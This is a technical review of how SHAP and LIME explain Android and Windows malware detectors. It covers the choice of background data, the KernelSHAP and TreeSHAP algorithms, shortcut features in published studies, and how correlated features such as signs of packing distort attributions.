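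By that reasoning, an analyst who wants to know why this detector flagged this file should prefer interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP better suits an analyst who wants to learn which properties go with malware in general. But interventional SHAP, like LIME, scores combinations of values that may not match any real program.

### The choice of background data

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional SHAP's attributions equal the average of the attributions obtained by comparing the program with each background program separately. Changing the background therefore changes what the program is compared with.

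The table shows interventional attributions for the same app, with both permissions and a score of 0.9, against three backgrounds:

| Background | Base value | A | B | What the attributions explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign apps, none with A or B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | why the app scores higher than these benign apps |
| The 100 mixed apps | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.33 | why it scores higher than the average app |
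| One family of text-sending malware, all with A and half with B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | why it scores higher than the rest of its family |

Permission A has a SHAP value of zero in the last row because every member of the family has that permission. The detector still relies on A and would score the app at 0.2 without it. An incident responder probably wants the benign background, while a reverse engineer who already knows the family may learn more from the family background.

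An analyst can also choose the background by the model's output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists this option among its Shapley variants. For malware, it could mean keeping only files that the detector scores as benign, which would include any malware it has missed.

A single row of zeros is a simple baseline. For a Drebin vector, it represents an app with none of the listed features and leaves only the app's own features (48 on average) to explain. But it also gives every absent feature an attribution of zero, so the explanation can't show when a lack of benign behaviour contributed to the verdict. In an EMBER vector, a zero timestamp means January 1970, and a byte histogram of all zeros describes no file. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary a zero baseline can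 be, using a linear model with one column for gender. A man's gender gets an attribution of zero if 0 stands for male and −10 if 1 does, although the two models make identical predictions.

### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. Each feature is either in the set or out of it, so d features make 2^d sets. Two permissions make four sets, an app with 48 active features makes about 281 trillion, and for EMBER-2018 the number of sets has 717 digits.

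KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for any type of model, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the sets:

1. Draw a sample of feature sets, called coalitions.
2. For each coalition, keep the program's own values for the features in it, fill in the others from each background program, and average the detector's scores. This gives v(S).
3. Give each coalition a weight that depends on its size.
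4. Fit a linear model to the values of v(S) by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients as the attributions.

This is close to LIME's procedure, but Lundberg and Lee derived the weights from the three properties:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For four features, the weights compare with those in the LIME example like this:

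| Features kept | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | infinite |

The infinite weights force the linear model to match the base value and the program's score exactly, which gives local accuracy. Among the other coalitions, those with only one feature or all but one get the largest weights. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition, but only estimates them when it uses a sample of coalitions. Step 2 fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so KernelSHAP is interventional in practice, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out.

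By default, the SHAP library draws 2d + 2,048 coalitions, which is 6,810 for EMBER-2018, or fewer than three per feature. With 100 background files, step 2 requires 681,000 detector scores to explain one file. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that KernelSHAP-style sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to give stable attributions for their experiments on a medical dataset with only 333 features.

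Since version 0.47, the library's KernelSHAP has also kept only ten features by default. It chooses them with a Lasso-type regression and gives the rest an attribution of zero. The ten attributions must still add up to the whole difference between the score and the base value. If a detector spreads its decision over hundreds of weak features, the ten receive credit that belongs to the others and look more important than they are. This differs from calculating all the attributions and showing the ten largest.

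### TreeSHAP

If a detector is built from boosted trees, v(S) is easy to estimate for each tree. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree. Where the tree tests a feature in S, the algorithm follows the branch that the file takes. Where the tree tests a feature outside S, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training files went each way.

Repeating this for all 2^d sets would still be impractical. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, TreeSHAP, handles all of them in one pass through the tree. On the way down, it tracks the share of sets that would reach each branch, separately for each set size because the Shapley weight depends on size. At each end point, it calculates how much that end point's score contributes to every feature tested along the path. A boosted detector adds up the outputs of its trees, so TreeSHAP can add up their attributions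 too.

TreeSHAP's running time grows at most in proportion to T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree and D the greatest depth. For Joyce and colleagues' detector, which has 500 trees of up to 64 end points, the product would be 3.2 million if the trees were ten levels deep, a small computation. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. TreeSHAP draws no random coalitions, so it returns the same attributions every time with the same settings. Its speed and repeatability make it the usual choice for LightGBM and XGBoost detectors.

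The procedure above is the path-dependent mode, which needs no separate background data because the trees store the training counts. TreeSHAP also has an interventional mode, which compares the file with each background file in turn, calculates the exact Shapley values for each pair and averages them. Its running time grows with T · L · R, where R is the number of background files. Lundberg and colleagues used 200, and the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000.

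Both modes are exact for their own value function, but the path-dependent one has an odd value function. For the two-permission detector, with the 100 apps as both training and background data, the attributions are:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests A first | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree tests B first | 0.27 | 0.40 |

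The two trees in the last two rows give the same score for any given app. In the tree that tests A first, the counts at the test for B come only from apps on the same side of the A test, so v({A}) is the conditional value, 0.50. The counts at the A test come from all the apps, so v({B}) is the interventional value, 0.41. In the tree that tests B first, v({B}) is the conditional value and v({A}) is the interventional value, which reverses the ranking of A and B.

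*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the general problem that path-dependent attributions vary with how training built the trees. Interventional attributions depend only on the detector's inputs and outputs, which is a good reason to prefer them for explaining a verdict. However, current versions of the SHAP library default to the interventional mode only if the user supplies background data, and to the path-dependent mode otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different feature rankings for the same file because only one supplied background data.

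### Attributions in log-odds

The worked examples use scores between 0 and 1, but LightGBM and XGBoost classifiers add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of malware. TreeSHAP explains this total by default. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and positive values mean malware is more likely than not.

How much an attribution changes the probability therefore depends on the rest of the total. An attribution of 1.0 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. For a file with a total of 8, subtracting an attribution of 2.0 lowers the probability from 99.97% to 99.75%, so even a large attribution may make no difference to the verdict. Only the total can be converted to a probability.

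TreeSHAP can explain probabilities directly, but only in interventional mode. A scikit-learn random forest already outputs probabilities, so an attribution of 0.1 means ten percentage points. Attribution sizes from a random forest can't be compared directly with those from LightGBM.

### From single files to a global ranking

A maintainer who wants to know what a detector relies on overall can calculate SHAP values for many files and average their absolute sizes:

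Iⱼ = (1/n) · Σ |φⱼ(x)|, over n files x

Ranking the features by Iⱼ gives the usual SHAP bar chart. Iⱼ uses absolute values so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel, but as a result the chart doesn't show whether a feature pushes the verdict towards malware or away from it.

The average also mixes how strong an effect is with how common it is. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 4.0 in 1% of files and zero in the rest, and another has 0.05 in every file. The first averages 0.04 and ranks lower, although it may decide the verdict whenever it appears. An unusual call that only one malware family makes could easily rank too low to appear on the chart. Lundberg and colleagues recommend summary plots instead. These show one dot per file for each feature, so rare, strong effects and their direction stay visible.

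In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, Islam and Khan (2026) trained random forests on two collections of Android apps, PerMalDroid and NATICUSdroid. READ_PHONE_STATE had the highest average absolute SHAP value in both models, so a bar chart of either would rank it first. But in the NATICUSdroid model, having the permission mostly pushed apps towards malware, while in the PerMalDroid model it pushed some apps towards malware and others towards benign, depending on what else they contained.

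The ranking also depends on which files go into the average. When Islam and Khan applied the PerMalDroid models to NATICUSdroid apps, READ_PHONE_STATE became much more important and the SMS permissions became less important. A global SHAP ranking therefore describes a detector on a particular collection of files, and the same detector may have a different ranking on this year's malware than on last year's.

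## What SHAP and LIME have shown about Android and Windows detectors

Researchers have used SHAP and LIME to find out whether a malware detector relies on a shortcut, to describe what the members of a malware family have in common, and to justify the verdict on a single program. A shortcut is a feature that separates malicious from benign files in the training data for a reason unrelated to what the malware does. For example, a feature may separate them only because the malicious files are older than the benign ones.

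In much of this work, researchers judge explanations by whether they look right. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, distinguish agreement with what a human expert would expect from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computes. They describe the case study as a common method in malware research, in which researchers discuss a few explanations and point out that the features make sense. A case study can show that an explanation is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the data or the program and checking whether the detector responds as the explanation predicts.

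### Finding shortcuts in the training data

Android researchers often combine an old malware collection with benign apps freshly downloaded from a store. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues examined whether this practice partly explains why published detectors reach 99% accuracy in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022). They collected 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps dating from 2010 to 2020. They rebuilt Drebin, several models that they explained with LIME, and XMal, a neural network that reports its own feature weights. XMal and the LIME models used only 154 permissions and function calls.

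The table shows Drebin's results for five mixtures of dates, each with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. An "added" feature is one that Android introduced partway through the decade, such as a new permission. The last two columns give the share of apps whose ten most important features included an added one.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy | Malware with an added feature in its top ten | Benign apps with one |
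|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% | 49% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 14% | 11% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 48% | 67% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% | 90% |

Two of these mixtures use the same malware, 9,000 apps from 2018–2020. When the benign apps came from the same years, 14% of the malware had an added feature in its top ten, compared with 93% when the benign apps came from 2010–2012. The change in the explanations therefore came from the age of the benign apps.

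Individual features also counted towards malware or benign depending on the ages of the apps. Google's advertising screen, which apps could include only from 2013, counted towards malware when the malware was newer and towards benign when the benign apps were newer. The call getDeviceId, which reads the phone's identity number and was deprecated by Android in 2017, counted strongly towards malware when the malware was old.

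The LIME list that Fan and colleagues published for one app included a call that reads the device's identity, which looks like a sign of spying. According to Liu and colleagues, the malware in Fan and colleagues' study dated from 2010 to 2017 and the benign apps from 2019 to 2020, so the call may have marked the app as old.

Liu and colleagues then tested the explanation by swapping the dates. They trained Drebin on new malware and old benign apps, then tested it on old malware and new benign apps. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 10%. With the opposite swap, accuracy was 14%. A detector that had learned nothing useful would score about 50% on balanced data, so these results mean that Drebin was systematically classifying apps by age.

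The swap shows that Drebin relied on dates, but not that it relied on the particular features in the explanations. Some other top-ten features mattered only when the benign apps were recent, although Android's documentation doesn't mark them as new. The evidence from LIME is more mixed. For a random forest, LIME put a feature that Android had added in the top ten for 82% of benign apps and under 1% of malware, which fits the pattern. But features that Android had removed or deprecated appeared about equally often for both classes. The forest still reached 98.7% accuracy on mismatched dates with its 154 features, so a shorter feature list didn't remove the shortcut.

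The header of a Windows program (a PE file) has a timestamp that normally records when the program was compiled. In *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*, Ali (2026) trained six models on 2,000 EMBER-2018 files, half of them malicious, using 618 readable features. XGBoost was the most accurate, with 97% accuracy on 300 test files. SHAP ranked the timestamp first in five of the six models. The exception was an autoencoder trained only on benign files, which classified 48% of the test files correctly.

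In the random forest, seven of the other nine features in the top ten were byte-entropy columns for the highest-entropy parts of the file, so much of the list repeats the same information.

Ali interprets the timestamp as a sign of tampering, because malware authors often alter it to hide when they built a program. This is plausible, but the malicious and benign files may also come from different periods, as in the Android experiments. The agreement among five models doesn't settle the question, because all five learned from the same 1,400 files and could have learned the same shortcut. One test would be to train and evaluate a detector on malicious and benign files from the same months. High entropy is also ambiguous, because it often indicates packing, which legitimate vendors use too.

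Some detectors treat a program as a picture, typically with one grey pixel per byte. LIME and SHAP highlight regions of the picture, which an analyst can't interpret directly. In *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, de Jonge (2026) traced these regions back to the named sections of Windows files. The detector was ResNet-18, an image network. De Jonge also applied Grad-CAM, which finds important regions from the network's internal gradients.

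For PE files, all three methods ranked the sections .rdata, .data and .eh_frame highest. The first two hold the program's data, and .eh_frame holds tables used for handling errors. When de Jonge covered the three top-ranked sections for each malware family, accuracy fell below 50%. This supports the claim that the network needs those sections, but hiding a large part of any picture may lower accuracy, so covering other sections of the same size would be a useful comparison.

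Only some compilers write an .eh_frame section, and de Jonge warns that the network may be relying on traces of particular tools. The result therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about malicious behaviour.

Islam and Khan investigated why a detector fails on a different collection of apps. Their PerMalDroid dataset has 1,168 apps and 942 permissions, and their NATICUSdroid dataset has 29,332 apps and 86 permissions. Five kinds of tree-based model reached about 97% accuracy when trained and tested on NATICUSdroid. The same models reached 69–73% accuracy on PerMalDroid, where they caught 52–60% of the malware.

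According to SHAP values for the random forests, the PerMalDroid model relied heavily on permissions for text messages, drawing over other apps and starting when the phone boots, while the NATICUSdroid model gave more weight to location, the camera, accounts and storage. This difference may explain the result, since a detector that has learned the second pattern could easily miss malware that fits the first.

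Islam and Khan also compared the apps' permissions without using SHAP. Of the 261 malicious PerMalDroid apps that the NATICUSdroid forest missed, 59% had permissions closer to those of a benign training app than to those of any malicious one. Of the 341 it caught, 6% did. This is good evidence that much of the missed malware looked benign to the detector. The comparison doesn't test whether the permissions SHAP ranked highest caused the misses, and Islam and Khan call their SHAP results descriptive.

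### Describing a malware family

Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs*, chose their features so that a description of a malware family would tell an analyst what its programs do. They collected 48,372 apps, of which 26,913 were malicious. For each app, they built a function call graph, a map of which functions call which, and kept only calls to selected parts of Android, such as telephony, location and networking. They selected the 20 most distinctive calls per app, turned each into 25 numbers and gave the resulting grid to a neural network. They added up the SHAP values of each call's 25 numbers to get one attribution per call. The network classified 87% of the test apps correctly.

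The researchers then took ten apps from LockerPin, a ransomware family that locks the phone and changes its PIN, and published the top five calls for three of them. A call that resets the password appeared in all three lists, and one that locks the screen appeared in two. All three lists also included a routine call that opens a file packaged with the app. When the researchers averaged SHAP values over malware from many families, the result was harder to interpret because it mixed text messaging and Wi-Fi calls with functions for reading screen layouts.

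Soi and colleagues judged the LockerPin lists by comparing them with the family's known behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because calls picked at random could also match that behaviour. For another LockerPin app, they list ten calls, and eight of them concern device administration, the part of Android that controls locking and passwords. The network receives at most 20 calls per app. If eight of those 20 concern administration, five calls picked at random would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A convincing test would have to show that SHAP picks the relevant calls more often than chance.

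The dates in this collection are also unbalanced. About 93% of the dated malware is from before 2016, while 66% of the dated benign apps are from 2016 or later. Soi and colleagues noticed the imbalance and retrained the network with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps for each year. Its performance on later apps declined much as it had before, and they concluded that it had learned mainly from the features and not from the dates. That check measured the network's accuracy, so dates could still have influenced the SHAP lists.

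The researchers also ran XMal on the LockerPin app with ten listed calls. Its explanation listed internet access, the phone's state and permission to keep the phone awake, but it included nothing about locking. XMal has no features for locking functions, so no explanation tool could have listed one. The better description of the family therefore came at least partly from the choice of features.

In *XAI and Android Malware Models*, Kulkarni and Stamp (2024) studied a different task, classifying malware into ten families. They used 31,046 malicious apps from the KronoDroid collection and 468 features, including permissions and system calls recorded while the apps ran. A random forest did best, with 93% accuracy. In four models, SHAP gave its highest average attributions to the same two features, the number of dangerous permissions and the total number of permissions. These counts may help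 separate the families, but an analyst can learn almost nothing from them about what a family does.

The researchers also measured how much worse the random forest performed when they shuffled the values of one feature. TimesSubmitted was the third most important feature by this measure. The name suggests a count of how often people had sent the file to a scanning service, which is not a property of the app. A newly discovered app would have a low count whatever its family. The importance estimate (0.0021, with a spread of 0.0020) is too uncertain to prove that the model used a shortcut, but an odd feature near the top is a good reason to retrain without it. Kulkarni and Stamp compared the rankings from several tools and found that they often disagreed, but did not test which was right.

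### Justifying one verdict

An incident responder needs an explanation for the file at hand. Soi and colleagues give an example for a spyware app that their network classified correctly. Its five largest SHAP values belonged to these calls:

| Call | What it does | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| AssetManager.open | opens a file packaged with the app | 0.085 |
| WifiInfo.getMacAddress | reads the phone's network hardware address | 0.073 |
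| GsmCellLocation.getCid | identifies the current mobile cell | 0.067 |
| GsmCellLocation.getLac | identifies the area that cell belongs to | 0.061 |
| WifiManager.getConnectionInfo | reads details of the Wi-Fi connection | 0.046 |

Four of the five calls fit an app that tracks its user, but the one with the largest SHAP value doesn't. The list gives a reverse engineer specific calls to look for in the code, which is useful even if SHAP is wrong about their importance. It is only a plausible justification of the verdict, because the researchers did not remove these calls and score the app again.

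The feature list for a wrong verdict can look as convincing as the list for a correct one. Islam and Khan show a benign app that their model flagged as malware. SHAP attributed the error mainly to two permissions, one for receiving text messages and one for drawing over other apps. Banking malware could use the first to intercept security codes and the second to cover a real login screen with a fake one, so an analyst who saw only this explanation would have good reason to believe the false alarm.

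Kulkarni and Stamp found something similar with LIME. When a support vector machine correctly classified a ransomware app, LIME showed SEND_SMS as strong evidence for the right family. When the same model misclassified an app from the Malap family as BankBot, with a probability of 93%, SEND_SMS contributed to the error. Seeing SEND_SMS in an explanation therefore doesn't help an analyst tell which verdict to trust.

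Turning LIME and SHAP results into sentences can add errors. Ali gave the results to small language models, which wrote explanations for analysts, managers and ordinary users. In one example, LIME's features included zeros for relocations and debugging information, meaning the file had neither, but the language model cited the presence of both as grounds for suspicion. The explanation is fluent and sounds technical, so a reader who doesn't check the feature values could easily miss the mistake.

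### Why a plausible list is weak evidence

If all of a detector's features are permissions, every SHAP or LIME explanation will be a list of permissions, and many of them will sound dangerous whether or not the detector works. A list of dangerous permissions therefore doesn't show that the detector has learned what malware does.

A SHAP feature list can look plausible even when the detector is almost useless. In *Explaining the Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, Bragança, Rocha and colleagues trained XGBoost on seven Android datasets and used SHAP to list the top 30 features for each. One dataset, AndroidPermissions, has 20,000 malicious and 9,999 benign apps. The detector trained on it was right 67% of the time, the same score it would have got by calling every app malware, and it recognised only 13% of the benign apps. Its top features still included precise location,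 full internet access, the phone's identity and the user's contacts.

People can also find a suspicious use for almost any feature. In the MH-100K dataset, which has 24,833 features, one of the top 30 was writeFloat, a function that puts a decimal number into a message between programs. Bragança and colleagues suggest that malware could use it to pass private information to other programs or to an attacker's server. Malware could use many other functions the same way, and harmless apps also exchange numbers, so their suggestion adds little support to the ranking. The researchers do acknowledge that legitimate apps use many of the permissions in their lists.

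Even a plausible, faithful list of features can come from a poor detector. Suppose that all the malware in a training set commits text-message fraud and that none of the benign apps can send texts. A detector that flags every app with SEND_SMS would be perfectly accurate on similar data. SHAP would correctly attribute the detections entirely to that permission, and an analyst would find this reasonable. In use, the detector would flag ordinary messaging apps and miss ransomware that only locks the screen. The explanation correctly describes the detector's rule but doesn't show whether the rule works on other apps.

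An implausible list of top features is more informative than a plausible one, because an advertising library or a submission count near the top gives the maintainer something specific to investigate. A list without such features offers little reassurance, since getDeviceId looked like a sign of spying but also indicated an app's date.

Published claims often go further than SHAP plots can support. *CAFE-GB* (2026), which trains LightGBM on reduced feature sets, presents SHAP plots of the top 20 features for an Android dataset and for BODMAS. It concludes that the dominant features are "behaviorally meaningful malware characteristics rather than spurious correlations". A SHAP plot can't rule out spurious correlations, because a feature can describe real behaviour and still predict malware only as a result of how the dataset was assembled.

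Mohseni and colleagues object to using SHAP as evidence that a detector has "learned the right thing". They accept it as a limited diagnostic if analysts state which data distribution they used and check the results against knowledge of malware. Their experiments cover EMBER-2018, EMBER2024 and BODMAS. They use EMBER2024 to measure how strongly the feature groups depend on one another, not to identify which malicious behaviours a detector has learned.

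## How correlated features distort the explanation

SHAP and LIME give each feature its own number, as if it were a separate reason for the detector's verdict. Mohseni and colleagues argue that the features of a Windows program are too closely linked to be treated this way, and that SHAP's formal guarantees don't solve the problem. They prove four results about SHAP under correlation and report experiments on EMBER-2018, EMBER2024 and BODMAS. The proofs are sound, but the main experiment doesn't test the results they establish.

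### How packing links the features

A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and data, stores the result in a new section, and adds a short routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts. This changes most of the feature groups in an EMBER vector:

| Feature group | Typical change after packing |
|---|---|
| Byte-entropy histogram | most windows move close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte |
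| Byte histogram | the 256 shares even out, towards 0.4% each |
| Strings | readable messages, paths and web addresses disappear into the compressed data |
| Sections | names and sizes change, and one section has very high entropy |
| Imports | few functions remain, mostly those that the restoring routine needs |

All five changes result from packing, which no feature records directly. When an analyst sees them in an explanation, together they give only one reason to suspect the file.

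Mohseni and colleagues measured how closely the feature groups in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS are linked by averaging the absolute correlations between the columns of each pair of groups. In both datasets, the byte histogram, the strings and the byte-entropy histogram formed a cluster, with weaker links to the sections and the header. The cluster was tighter in BODMAS. They suggest packing, file size, compilers and traits of malware families as common causes, but note that correlations can't prove this.

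For EMBER2024, Mohseni and colleagues used a different measure, interaction information, which compares how much two feature groups jointly reveal about the label with the sum of what each reveals alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the data directories, header, digital signature and imports. They treat interaction information as another form of dependence between groups, but independent features can produce it too. Suppose a file is labeled malicious when two independent, fair coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. The EMBER2024 groups are surely correlated to some extent, because they describe the same file, but this measurement doesn't show it.

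### Why redundant features split the credit

Suppose m features are perfectly redundant, so that anyone who knows one of them can work out all the others. The detector uses only one of them, entropy. Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, then divides the credit as follows:

1. When no features are known, the assumed output is the average score.
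2. Adding any one of the m features reveals the value of entropy, so the assumed output jumps to the file's actual score.
3. Adding the others reveals nothing new, so the output stays the same.
4. In every ordering, the feature that comes first therefore gets the whole rise and the rest get zero.
5. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orderings, so its average is 1/m of the rise.

As a formula, for every redundant feature j:

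φⱼ = (f(x) − E[f(X)]) / m

Now suppose that the detector also uses one unrelated feature, a missing digital signature. The signs of packing raise the file's score by 0.8 above the average and the missing signature raises it by 0.15. The ranking depends on how many columns happen to reveal the packing:

| Redundant packing features | Credit for each | Credit for the missing signature |
|---|---|---|
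| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With eight packing features, the missing signature ranks first, although packing contributed more than five times as much to the score. A top-five list would show the signature and four packing features, leaving out half of the packing credit. Adding up the attributions of related features would recover packing's full 0.8, but the analyst would first have to know which features are related.

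A duplicate can also change the credit of features that have no copy, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The earlier detector had two features, permission A for sending texts and permission B for starting when the phone restarts. For an app with both, conditional SHAP gave 0.31 to A and 0.36 to B. Drebin also records whether an app listens for the BOOT_COMPLETED intent. If every app with permission B listens for it and no other app does, the intent is an exact copy of B. Adding it as a third feature leaves the detector's score for every app unchanged, but A's credit rises slightly to 0.32 and A now ranks first, because B and the intent get only 0.17 each.

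### Credit for features the detector ignores

In the packing example, seven of the eight features get credit although the detector never uses them. This doesn't require perfect redundancy. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if a detector uses only feature B, and a second feature R is merely correlated with B, conditional SHAP gives R

φ_R = ½ · (average score of files with the same value of R − average score of all files)

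R gets credit whenever knowing its value changes the expected score. The half appears because R contributes only in the ordering where it comes before B.

Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to files with high entropy and 0.1 to all others, and ignores the imports. Half of the files have high entropy, so the average score is 0.5. The file to be explained has high entropy and very few imports, a common sign of packing. The table shows its attributions with two different collections as background data:

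| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of files with few imports that have high entropy | 75% | 25% |
| Average score of files with few imports | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Attribution of few imports | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attribution of high entropy | +0.30 | +0.50 |

Having few imports seems to count towards malware with the first collection and towards benign with the second. The file and the detector are the same both times, and the detector doesn't use imports at all.

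Mohseni and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible but don't report one in real data. However, the link between packing and entropy varies. *Prevalence and impact of low entropy packing schemes in the malware ecosystem* finds that over 30% of 50,000 low-entropy Windows malware samples were packed. In a collection with many packed files with low entropy, signs of packing would be a much weaker predictor of entropy.

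Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the mode that uses the training counts stored in the trees, can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution even when the data stay the same. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two decision trees that make identical predictions, but the same feature gets a positive attribution in one and a negative one in the other. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces this kind of problem to a hidden assumption that the feature tested at a split is independent of the remaining features.

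### Impossible files in interventional SHAP

Interventional SHAP always gives zero to a feature that never affects the detector's output. The cost is that it scores mixtures of different files.

Mohseni and colleagues prove that these mixtures don't follow the distribution of real files if the feature groups are correlated. Drawing the known groups from one file and the missing groups from another makes the two parts independent, which they aren't in real files, so the two distributions must differ.

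Some mixtures of feature values can't occur in any file. Suppose a detector measures a file's entropy and its share of zero bytes. A packed file has an entropy of 7.9 bits per byte and almost no zeros, while a background file has low entropy and is 40% zeros. Interventional SHAP will score a vector that combines the packed file's entropy with the background file's share of zeros, but a file that is 40% zeros can't have an entropy above about 5.8 bits per byte.

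Other mixtures are merely rare, and the proof doesn't distinguish these from impossible ones. Mohseni and colleagues write that unrealistic combinations are the rule in these datasets. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured the links between groups but didn't count the unrealistic mixtures or measure how far those mixtures moved the attributions. The usual form of interventional SHAP also preserves the links among the missing features, because it draws them all from the same background file. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which breaks those links as well.

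Mixtures can determine the whole explanation. Take three detectors that give a score of 0.9 under different rules and 0.1 otherwise. Half of the background files are packed, with high entropy and few zeros, and the other half have low entropy and many zeros. For a packed file, the attributions are:

| Rule for a score of 0.9 | Interventional: entropy | Interventional: zero bytes | Conditional: entropy | Conditional: zero bytes |
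|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Few zero bytes | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The three detectors agree on the score of every background file. They differ only on feature combinations that the background data doesn't contain, which is the only reason their interventional attributions differ. Conditional SHAP never scores those combinations, so it gives all three detectors the same attributions.

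### The duplicate-feature experiment

To test the 1/m result, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, but not to the other two datasets, and measured how much SHAP credit moved to the copies. In the simplest version, they copied 20 features once each. With LightGBM, accuracy didn't change, but the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, and the copies received 2.262. The originals lost 49.5% of their attribution, compared with the 50% that the formula gives for m = 2.

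They then increased the number of added copies from 0 to 100 per feature group:

| | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of original attribution | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Median loss | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| Pattern | settled between 40% and 50% | erratic, with losses above 80% in some groups and gains in others |

Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed and conclude that only SHAP's division of the credit changed. But they almost certainly retrained both detectors on the table with the copied columns, and only the settings and the accuracy stayed the same. They explain LightGBM's plateau by saying that further copies "enter few or no splits", and XGBoost's erratic results by its "tie-breaking among exact duplicates". Both explanations require retraining, because a tree chooses its splits during training and can't use a column added afterwards.

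If the trees had stayed the same, TreeSHAP would have assigned no attribution to the copies, and the originals would have kept all of theirs. Kumar and colleagues point out that trees contain no information about features they don't use, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that a feature gets no attribution from a tree that never tests it.

Mohseni and colleagues also don't state which SHAP mode they ran. For tree models, the SHAP library offers interventional and path-dependent modes but no exact conditional one. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that the path-dependent mode doesn't approach the conditional values even with very large datasets, so it is not a good substitute. If they used TreeSHAP, they didn't run the method in their proof.

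Two of the results differ from what exact conditional SHAP would give. It must give a feature and its copy the same attribution, but the copies received about 10% more than the originals. The loss should also keep growing as a feature gets more copies, reaching 91% with ten, but LightGBM's levelled off below 50%.

The 49.5% loss probably has a simpler cause. If a detector retrained on pairs of identical columns picks each column about equally often, it relies on each for about half of its decisions. SHAP values then correctly show that the detector uses both. With one copy per feature, either this or the conditional formula would produce a loss of about half, so the test can't distinguish between them.

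The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the 1/m result, though that result is already proved mathematically for exact copies. Researchers still don't know how much credit conditional SHAP moves between real features that only partly overlap, such as entropy and strings. To find out, they would have to leave the trees unchanged and estimate the missing values with a second model.

The experiment does show that a maintainer who adds a redundant column and retrains may find that an important feature has lost half its attribution, even though the detector performs as well as before. Switching to interventional SHAP wouldn't prevent this, because the retrained detector really does base its decisions on both columns. The maintainer would have to change the feature table instead, for example by removing redundant columns before training.

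### The dispute over the value function

Researchers disagreed about conditional and interventional SHAP well before anyone applied the argument to malware. Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional rule and think it is a mistake to try to make SHAP more truly conditional. They distinguish an object's properties from the numbers entered into an algorithm. On this view, an impossible file is a legitimate test input. No program has an entropy of 7.9 bits and 40% zero bytes, but anyone can enter those two values into a detector, and the output helps to show which of them the detector uses.

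Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four features at random from 561 smartphone-sensor measurements and trained a model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, interventional attributions came closer than conditional ones to the correct values. But they had defined the correct value as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional formula for a linear model. Conditional attributions could not have come closer under that definition, so the result adds little to the argument.

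Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22" because both have problems. Interventional SHAP depends on how a model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data, where it has learned little. Conditional SHAP requires a separate model of how all the features are related, and someone must decide which features to include, which can change the explanation, as in the example of the duplicated permission.

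Kumar and colleagues discuss a repair proposed by Frye and colleagues that uses only orderings that place causes before their effects. A feature that is an exact copy of another, and merely an effect of it, then gets no credit. But the repair depends on knowing the causes, and Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation. It would be hard to apply to packing, because packing affects entropy, strings and imports but isn't itself among the features.

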